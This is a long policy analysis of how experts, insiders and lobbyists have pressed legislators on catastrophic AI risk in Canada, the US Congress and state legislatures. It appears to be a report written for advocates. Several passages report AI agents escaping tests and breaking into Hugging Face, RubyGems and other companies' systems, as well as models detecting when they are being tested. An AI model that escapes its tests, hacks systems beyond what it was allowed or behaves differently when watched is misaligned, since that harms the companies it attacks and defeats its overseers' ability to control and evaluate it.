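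Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal, agreed with the witnesses about the risk but was pessimistic about a treaty. He asked whether they wanted to halt the development of AI or its use. At the earlier meeting he had asked whether it would be better to regulate only use, much as IBM proposed in 2023. Rules on use work when a person chooses to do harm with a system, but they do little about loss of control, where the system could be dangerous before anyone uses it for a particular purpose.

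The ethics committee's January witness list included Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, and Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI. According to the committee's official transcript, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, spoke on 2 February, as did the AI researcher David Krueger and Canada's privacy commissioner.

The hearings' clearest result was that Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, appeared before the committee on 5 February 2026, according to the minutes of evidence. The previous November, the chair had said on the record that the committee had asked him to appear eight or nine times. Members raised his absence again in December, along with his remark that Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". These repeated public complaints may have helped secure his appearance.

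The committee does not seem to have published a report on its study by early December 2026. Other Canadian committees heard about catastrophic risk too, with mixed results:

- The Senate's human rights committee took evidence from ControlAI. The executive summary of the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* leads with jobs, inequality and workplace surveillance.
- The House industry committee finished its hearings in June and planned to report in the autumn. Giuliani (2026), writing for the disarmament group Mines Action Canada, complains that the study lacked focus on AI safety and that autonomous weapons came up only once, in Bengio's testimony.
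- The Senate of Canada has given its social affairs committee until 31 December 2026 to report on AI.

On 1 December, Legree (2026) reported in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* that several parties were interested in a permanent committee on AI. Such a committee would help future witnesses because it could build expertise and follow up on earlier testimony.

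### Bernie Sanders's private briefing

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, held a closed briefing instead of a hearing. A week beforehand, Curi (2026) reported in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* that Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra would speak to senators of both parties for an hour on 16 September. Cotra, an independent researcher, had investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan noted that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

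The timing was good because, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026), Republican and Democratic senators had just sent OpenAI separate demands for information about the breach. Cotra could explain the breach to them as someone outside the company.

The briefing went ahead, and Tegmark afterwards believed that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously. He told Fox that he wanted an "FDA for AI", an agency like the one that approves medicines in the United States (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). But Tegmark's impression of the lawmakers is weak evidence, and there seems to be no public list of the senators who attended, so outsiders cannot tell whether the experts reached anyone who doubted them.

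A week later, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reported that violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The briefing probably did not cause the bill, because both sponsors were already worried and a bill that creates an agency normally takes longer than a week to draft.

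The rest of the Senate did not act, and three experts with an hour could hardly have overcome the political obstacles. Two days before the briefing, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that Congress had not agreed on what to do. On the day of the briefing, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone. By 29 September, the bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That same day, Speaker Mike Johnson appeared at the White House with AI executives and promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

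### Public or private

In a closed briefing, senators can admit confusion without giving opponents material for a campaign advertisement, and experts can discuss details that would help an attacker if they were public. But people outside the room can't check the experts' claims, journalists and later committees can't quote them, and a senator who was convinced can later deny it.

The choice of guests probably matters more than whether a session is public, and a closed format does not favour either side of the debate. In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums on AI, where company heads were prominent among the guests. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a plan that called for $32 billion a year for AI research and development and left most of the rule-making to committees.

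Experts who can both brief members privately and testify should probably give the briefing first. Members then ask better questions at the hearing, and the important answers still reach the public record.

### Who gets to speak

No one appears to keep an official count of who testifies on AI. The table counts witnesses in the cases above. For Canada, it covers five ethics committee meetings between November 2025 and February 2026, but only the first hour of the December meeting, so it does not represent the whole study.

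| Hearing or briefing | AI developers | Academics and independent researchers | AI safety organisations | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate, May and July 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Canadian ethics committee | 0 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Sanders briefing, 2026 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Three of the seven Canadian witnesses had ties to ControlAI. They included Leahy and Alfour, whose company does safety research. The other four were Guilmain, the privacy commissioner, the minister and the head of a group that helps people harmed by chatbots.

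None of the 22 witnesses came mainly to argue that catastrophic risk is negligible. Guilmain, the most sceptical, is a lawyer, and he doubted the case for new laws more than the technical claims. The lack of a strong technical sceptic helps campaigners briefly but weakens the committee's record. If a minister later asks why the committee ignored scientists who think the danger is remote, members will have no exchange with such a scientist to cite. People who fear catastrophe should suggest a strong technical sceptic to the clerk themselves.

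Sceptics have had success where they gave evidence. After receiving many written submissions, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded in February 2024 that existential risks would almost certainly not appear within three years and very likely not within ten. It told the government to pay more attention to nearer-term risks and to AI's opportunities.

In a later British inquiry, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, questioned Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone could control superintelligence. The committee's report made 20 recommendations, including new duties for AI developers and a ban on systems that infer people's emotions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The government has two months to reply to such a report, while Congress has no general rule requiring a reply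 to its committees' recommendations.

### How testimony fails

Legislators who hear two confident experts disagree can choose the one they prefer. After Bourgon and Guilmain spoke, the Conservative MP Gabriel Hardy sorted opinion on AI into doomers, realists and enthusiasts. He put Bourgon among the doomers and called Guilmain "rather realistic". An MP who has labelled a witness a doomer can easily discount that witness's new evidence. Yet the two witnesses agreed on several points, including that today's AI is useful and that Canada could learn from Britain. Witnesses who know who else is on the panel can find points of agreement beforehand and state them early, so that members see what remains in dispute.

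Forecasts with dates can also turn into false alarms. Leahy told the Canadian committee that leading scientists estimate superintelligence could arrive by 2030, without mentioning those who expect it much later.

In July 2023, Dario Amodei told senators there was a substantial risk that within two or three years AI would fill in the missing steps for a large biological attack. This was a good way to present the risk because he named a capability and a period, so people could check the forecast. The safeguards against biological misuse that companies added in 2025 suggest that a senator who acted on the forecast would not look foolish, though they do not prove Amodei right.

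Company witnesses may also abandon policies they asked for. Two years after proposing a licensing agency, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous". By September 2026 OpenAI was the company most supportive of that committee's bipartisan safety talks, according to Gold and Wu. Views can change for good reasons, such as a badly drafted bill or a new competitor. After a hearing, senators could send a company's executives the wording of a clause and ask in writing whether the company will back it, to find out how firm its support is.

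## Warnings from inside AI companies

When legislators question an AI company, they depend on what its executives choose to tell them. On 31 August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI answered a letter from Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. The reply did not mention that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives had replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Casar and 19 other House Democrats, citing The New York Times, complained about the omission in October.

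On the day of the two employees' letter, OpenAI reported that its new monitors had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. A replay is easier than live monitoring because engineers know what they are looking for, but the result suggests the employees had a valid point.

### Why legislators listen, and what insiders can't tell them

Insiders know about failed tests, weak security and overruled objections that nobody outside the company can see. Many also risk a personal loss by speaking, which makes them more credible, because few people would risk much for a warning they didn't believe. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get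 AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

Confidentiality agreements often cover the documents that would prove a claim, so a legislator may hear the conclusion without the evidence. Equity gives current staff a reason to keep quiet, and people who have left may still own shares in their old employer or a rival. A researcher on one team may also know little about what another team or the board has decided. Employees who think the safety work is adequate rarely resign over it, so legislators hear mostly from those who are most worried.

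### Legal protection in late 2026

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal protections cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct. Building a model that people might lose control of is generally legal, so an employee who warns about it often has no protection.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Who can receive the report |
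|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Staff of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents | Breaches of the act, or a specific danger of a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate |
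| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and some contractors | Illegal conduct, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies, including legislators and their staff |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Employees of AI companies | Illegal conduct, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security | Managers, federal agencies and members of Congress |
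| Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 | Workers | Several kinds of wrongdoing, and likely danger to anyone's health or safety | Employers, listed regulators, MPs on matters within those regulators' remits, and others under stricter conditions |

Canada's main whistleblower law covers federal public servants, so staff of private AI companies there have little protection beyond a ban on punishing people who report crimes to the police.

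California's whistleblower protections are weaker than they sound. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger may not be covered, because managing risk is not part of the job. The damage threshold limits protection further, since an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in would have had to argue that it could lead to a disaster large enough to meet it.

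Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal bill in May 2025, and it had still not passed in late August 2026. In June he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same text, but also covering contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment was the text's best chance of a vote, since Congress almost always passes the defence bill. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

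### An employee's choices, in order

Reporting a concern internally is the easiest option and may fix the problem. SB 53 requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. New York's law generally expects employees to try telling their employer first, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. But employees who report under their own names expose themselves to possible retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in a case like this. A dated, written report helps because, under SB 53, the burden of proof shifts to the company if the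 employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal.

If managers do nothing, the employee can go to a regulator, which can demand documents that the employee could not safely take. In California, that regulator is the attorney general. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) takes reports that a company has misled investors, and its rules bar companies from obstructing people who contact it. But no federal agency is responsible for investigating serious AI incidents, as JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen complained to Common Dreams.

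The next step is to contact a legislator confidentially. New York's law lists members of Congress, state legislators and their employees as people who may receive a disclosure, so an engineer in Manhattan has clearer legal protection than one in San Francisco. California's SB 53 mentions "a federal authority", and a court would have to decide whether that includes a senator. An office's promise of confidentiality is not legally binding. The employee should therefore see a lawyer first, and can have the lawyer describe the problem to the office in general terms to find out whether it would act.

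Employees who testify put the facts on the record but lose any anonymity. A committee can subpoena a witness who is already willing to appear, which helps if an employer later accuses the witness of volunteering confidential information. Intimidating a congressional witness is a crime, but no general federal law stops a private employer from firing one for testifying. California's older whistleblower statute covers testimony to a public body, but only about violations of law.

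A public resignation can reach far more people than any of these but has the least protection. None of the American laws in the table lists the press or social media as a recipient. Former employees remain bound by their confidentiality agreements and lose access to new information. People with specific, checkable facts should usually try a regulator or legislator before going public. Someone who mainly objects to the whole industry's direction has little a regulator could use and may do better to speak publicly.

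### The 2024 letter and hearing

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate public disclosure when other channels had failed.

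Three months later, on 17 September, Blumenthal and Hawley's Senate subcommittee heard four insiders: Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board; William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Saunders, who had signed the letter, told senators that for long periods security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal OpenAI's most advanced models, a claim they could investigate. Grassley introduced his bill eight months after the hearing. It addresses the letter's main complaint, but Grassley had worked on whistleblower law for decades and might have written it anyway.

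### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

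Coxon wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt to promote the technology. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation for Anthropic. He still owned equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before, but he criticised both companies, so it is hard to see how the warning would have made him money.

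He disclosed very little. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead of its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also said that models can now detect when someone is testing them, which was true but already public. Legislators heard a well-placed person's judgement about the future, whereas Saunders had described a specific failure.

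Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Common Dreams quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, as saying that people with such fears continue their work because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible developers would otherwise develop the technology first.

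Coxon's and Hubinger's timeframes are easy to confuse. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) gives Coxon's deadline as "within a decade". The views of three people from one company do not show what everyone who builds AI believes, and Hubinger's estimate is higher than the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

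### Congress reacts

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that by Friday of that week dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee, an idea Ted Lieu had already pitched privately to House Democratic leaders. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who co-sponsored Lieu's kill-switch bill, urged "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he was working with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, to draft a bill on catastrophic risks.

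The House had only four working days left before the election, and Speaker Johnson planned to use the floor for a narrow bill on data centres.

Coxon was only partly responsible for the alarm. In August, 51 House Democrats had already written to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that escaped from tests and hacked other companies, and had called for hearings, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. Coxon's post gave legislators a reason to discuss the problem that week, but it would probably have had much less effect without the break-ins as evidence.

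Local legislators offered former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon a hearing sooner than Congress did. Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's city council, asked him to testify alongside AI company representatives on 5 October, while members considered a package of AI bills (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

### Which objections hold up

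The ranking Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who arrive with "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. Other members' reactions show that this is not a general rule, at least in the first week. Ranking members usually become chairs when their party wins control, so this sceptic may well decide in January which AI hearings the committee holds. An insider meeting such a person would do better to start with a documented failure than with an extreme prediction. The same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI, mainly to spare their own staff from having to learn the subject.

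Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings as fear of data centres and change, expressed in well-crafted tweets. He told a defence conference that competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with government could manage the risks, according to The Korea Daily. But the warnings were based on more than fear, because AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and Coxon thinks competition will make companies cut corners. Michael also had a quarrel with Anthropic, Coxon's former employer. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Anthropic had sued, and the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other providers. Michael could fairly have objected that Coxon's posts contained almost no new evidence.

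Wimbish and Dayen (2026) make a more serious case in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in The American Prospect. They argue that mass panic is the worst setting for sound policy, and that AI companies, which are quickly spending their investors' money, may want a slowdown for financial reasons. Days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the biggest AI firms coordinate on a slower pace. Wimbish and Dayen see signs of a cartel in that proposal and in reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up their own standards body.

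Legislators should take that seriously when a company asks for public money or an exemption from competition law. It doesn't show that the warnings were false or that the companies arranged them. Sam Altman responded to the safety concerns by ruling out an OpenAI stock market flotation that year. This delayed a chance to raise a great deal of money, though it also spared the company from opening its accounts to public investors. Wimbish and Dayen themselves relay a report that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before Hugging Face. Members of Congress had reason to be alarmed by that, regardless of who stood to profit.

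They also ask in their article why anyone should panic when existing laws are available. Those laws cover much of what has already gone wrong, since regulators can act against companies that deceive customers and victims of a break-in can sue. But the laws mostly work after the harm is done, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. The gaps in whistleblower protection are another reason to doubt that existing law is enough.

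### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company has not said publicly what the information was.

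The three replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) describes the letter. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to them was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

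Casar and his colleagues also took up press reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats on the encrypted messaging app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, according to Constantin.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. An employer can reasonably see vanishing messages to someone outside the company as concealment, but many people in AI safety use them routinely, and their use doesn't show what the messages contained. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule about information while trying to make the technology safer. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by describing the kind of information involved without publishing it.

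Whistleblower law would probably not have helped them much. SB 53 protects disclosures to officials, managers and certain colleagues, and the federal bill would add members of Congress, but neither list includes an outside evaluator or a friend at a nonprofit. AI safety researchers routinely discuss their work with people at other organisations, often with their employer's approval. Staff who want to raise a concern now have good reason to get written permission before talking to outside researchers, and to keep such conversations off their personal phones. Some may go to a legislator sooner than they otherwise would, because the law protects those disclosures at least slightly better, and others will say nothing. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

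*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that, for now, only AI companies decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Casar and his colleagues tried to change that with a letter asking Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also asked him 11 sets of questions, including whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns, and gave him until 13 November to answer. Altman was free to ignore a letter from the minority party, but from January a Democratic committee chair will be able to subpoena the records of the company's investigation.

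## Professional lobbying on AI bills

A warning from an insider may convince a legislator that AI needs new rules, but professional lobbyists do much of the work of writing those rules and finding votes for them. AI companies employ far more lobbyists than safety groups do. Safety groups have still helped pass laws in California and New York, though only after both governors rejected stronger versions.

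### What a lobbyist does

Besides attending meetings, lobbyists draft bills and amendments, look for sponsors on the right committee, count likely votes and warn sponsors which colleagues are wavering. They also supply research and sometimes write the speeches that members give on the floor.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington group that lobbied Congress for binding safety rules until 2025, did many of these things. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, described the work in a funding appeal. CAIP wrote a model bill that would require private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block a release if the audit looked inadequate. It published the first version in April 2024. To appeal to Republicans, it rewrote the bill a year later to rely more on private auditors and less on officials.

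Three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their AI bills. Green-Lowe says such changes would, for instance, strengthen a safety office or keep its officials financially independent. None of the three bills passed. CAIP also submitted fifteen proposals for the annual defence and spending bills.

Some useful lobbying takes little effort. In 2024, the Nucleic Acid Screening Act would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA, to make it harder for a terrorist to order bioweapon ingredients by post. CAIP was its only listed endorser, though another safety group could probably have read the bill and endorsed it in an afternoon. Green-Lowe argues that when no advocates endorse a bill like this, Congress concludes that experts don't consider the risk important.

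Lobbyists also need to know who else supports or opposes a proposal. Green-Lowe says offices often asked what other groups thought of CAIP's ideas, because most offices want to back only bills with a good chance of passing.

### Help for allies, and the advantage of the status quo

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that the main purpose of lobbying is to help allied legislators do more, rather than to change minds or buy votes. Legislators have too little staff time for all the issues they care about, and lobbyists who specialise in a few of those issues can do some of the work. This would help explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them.

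Hall and Deardorff think lobbying works more like a matching grant, where the lobbyist's help depends on the legislator's own effort, than like help with no conditions. Suppose a senator's technology aide has 40 hours a month and spends 10 of them on AI. If a lobbyist writes a speech that the senator was going to give anyway, the aide saves four hours and, dividing them in the usual way, spends one on AI and three on other subjects. If the lobbyist instead offers an hour of drafting for every hour the aide spends on an AI bill, the aide's 10 hours produce 20 hours of work on the bill, and the better return may persuade the senator to put in more time.

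"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially those who can advance a bill, such as committee chairs. It also explains why groups with no money or voters to offer still get meetings, since good research reduces the work a legislator's staff has to do.

The theory applies less well when few legislators have a view on the subject. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to persuade legislators, but think the conditions for it are relatively uncommon. Catastrophic AI risk met those conditions in 2023, and ControlAI's briefings were a way to create allies. Congress now has dozens of members who want to act on AI, so a new group there would probably achieve more by drafting for a few of them than by trying to persuade another member.

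Lobbying campaigns often fail even when they have allies. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Policy changes were rare but usually large.

Money can still matter, but its effect is hard to see because wealthy groups often lobby alongside poor ones, so both win or lose together, and a strong campaign tends to provoke a strong response. Existing policy may also favour the groups that won earlier fights. There are no binding federal safety rules for AI, so a company that wants none only has to prevent a vote.

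The same companies have less success when they seek change themselves. In 2025, several large technology firms lobbied for a federal moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

### Registration and tax rules

The main American lobbying law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act, covers people who lobby for pay. An organisation must register if an employee makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over three months, and if the organisation spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. Every quarter, it must then report its total lobbying spending and the issues it lobbied on. Volunteers who visit Congress do not have to register, and testimony to a committee doesn't count as a lobbying contact. California, New York and other states have their own rules.

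Tax status determines how much lobbying a nonprofit may do. Most American charities are 501(c)(3) organisations, whose donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, but lobbying cannot be a substantial part of their work. A charity can choose to replace this vague limit with a formula, which allows 20% of the first $500,000 it spends, 15% of the next $500,000 and smaller shares after that, up to $1 million in all. A charity that spends $1 million a year can therefore spend $175,000 on lobbying, but no more than a quarter of that, $43,750, on urging the public to contact legislators. Explaining AI risk to a senator does not count as lobbying unless the charity takes a position on specific legislation.

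A 501(c)(4) group can lobby without limit for its cause and do some election work, but donors can't deduct their gifts, and tax law discourages private foundations from paying for lobbying. Some organisations set up both a charity and a 501(c)(4). The Center for AI Safety, for example, is a charity with a separate Action Fund that lobbies.

Britain's register has much larger gaps. It covers only consultant lobbyists, who work for paying clients, and only when they contact ministers or the most senior civil servants. A company's own lobbyists don't have to register. Departments publish their ministers' meetings separately, but Transparency International UK points out that transparency rules do not cover MPs. ControlAI does its own lobbying, so it does not appear in the register, and an AI company's own staff can also meet the same MPs without registering. British charities may campaign for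 a change in the law that serves their purposes, but such campaigning cannot become their only purpose.

Canada's register is more revealing because it includes in-house lobbyists whose activity exceeds a certain threshold, and they must report many of their meetings with MPs and senators.

### Who gets access

lgonza and the co-author used Britain's published records to count at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings between October 2024 and the end of 2025. Of these, 314 were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), or about five a week. Industry voices there outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department's ministers, more than the 28 for every non-industry voice combined. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting in total, and none at DSIT.

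These figures can't be compared directly with ControlAI's parliamentary meetings, of which there were at least 160. Ministers run the government's AI policy, while ControlAI mostly briefed backbench MPs and peers, and nobody publishes how often AI companies meet those MPs and peers. The count also leaves out special advisers and informal contact. The two authors want ControlAI to receive more money, which gives them a reason to stress the imbalance, although they say that meeting companies is part of a minister's job.

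DSIT's bias towards business also looks fairly normal for British government. Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field* (2025) found that businesses made up 82.6% of those who met ministers and officials at the departments it studied, while civil society and consumer groups, academics and unions together made up 8.2%. That is a ratio of about ten to one, compared with 8.7 to 1 at DSIT, though the two studies sorted groups differently.

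Other counts show a similar pattern. Democracy for Sale's *“Shocking” scale of Big Tech’s influence over Labour* found 90 ministerial meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the second half of 2024. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) found that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had 15 meetings with big American technology and AI companies in the first three months of 2025. In the Lords, Baroness Jones called the charge that the government listens only to big technology companies "as unfair as it is unfounded". Advocates can check DSIT ministers' meetings in the department's *Ministerial gifts, hospitality, travel and meetings with external organisations*, but DSIT did not publish the records for January to March 2026 until July.

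American disclosures include dollar amounts. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Quartz (2026) put their second-quarter spending at $1.97 million and $1.2 million. Older technology companies spend much more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the same quarter, 61% more than a year earlier.

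Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026). By comparison, CAIP's government relations team had three people. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI in 2025 across all employers, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Sludge (2026) describes them as overwhelmingly working for corporate interests. Smaller businesses are also starting to lobby. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reported that more than 100 newcomers had hired lobbyists for the first time.

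These totals don't show how much a company spent on any one bill, or which side it took. Large technology companies also lobby on tax, trade and data centres. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the subjects Anthropic lobbies on. POGO notes that some AI companies favour more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation.

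### Three state bills

California's SB 1047 was the first major test of whether safety groups could get a strong AI law passed despite industry opposition. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February 2024. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and organise support. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

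The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and yearly outside audits. Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. Meta, Google, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener accepted many of them in August. The amended bill no longer created a dedicated state office to oversee frontier models or exposed developers to perjury charges over their safety statements. It also limited when the state could seek penalties before any harm had occurred. The main opponents still opposed the bill after these changes. Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it.

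Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed SB 1047. Green-Lowe cites the pressure they put on Newsom as evidence that federal politicians can block a state law without passing one of their own. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

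The sponsors had made concessions to a company that might support them, but those concessions didn't address the main objection of the governor, who had the final say. A lobbyist should find out early what the person with the final say on a bill would accept.

Wiener did more or less that the following year. Newsom had appointed a group of experts, and Wiener built SB 53 around their report, which favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Late amendments had narrowed its whistleblower protections, which shows that opponents can weaken a bill even when they fail to stop it.

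New York Democrats Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. It would have barred companies from releasing models that posed too great a danger, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. An industry and research alliance that included Meta and IBM called it unworkable. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing most of the text with California's, then signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended law drops the bar on release and cuts the fines, but it keeps a faster reporting deadline than California's and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator.

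| Provision | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to hold back a model that is too dangerous | Yes | No | No |
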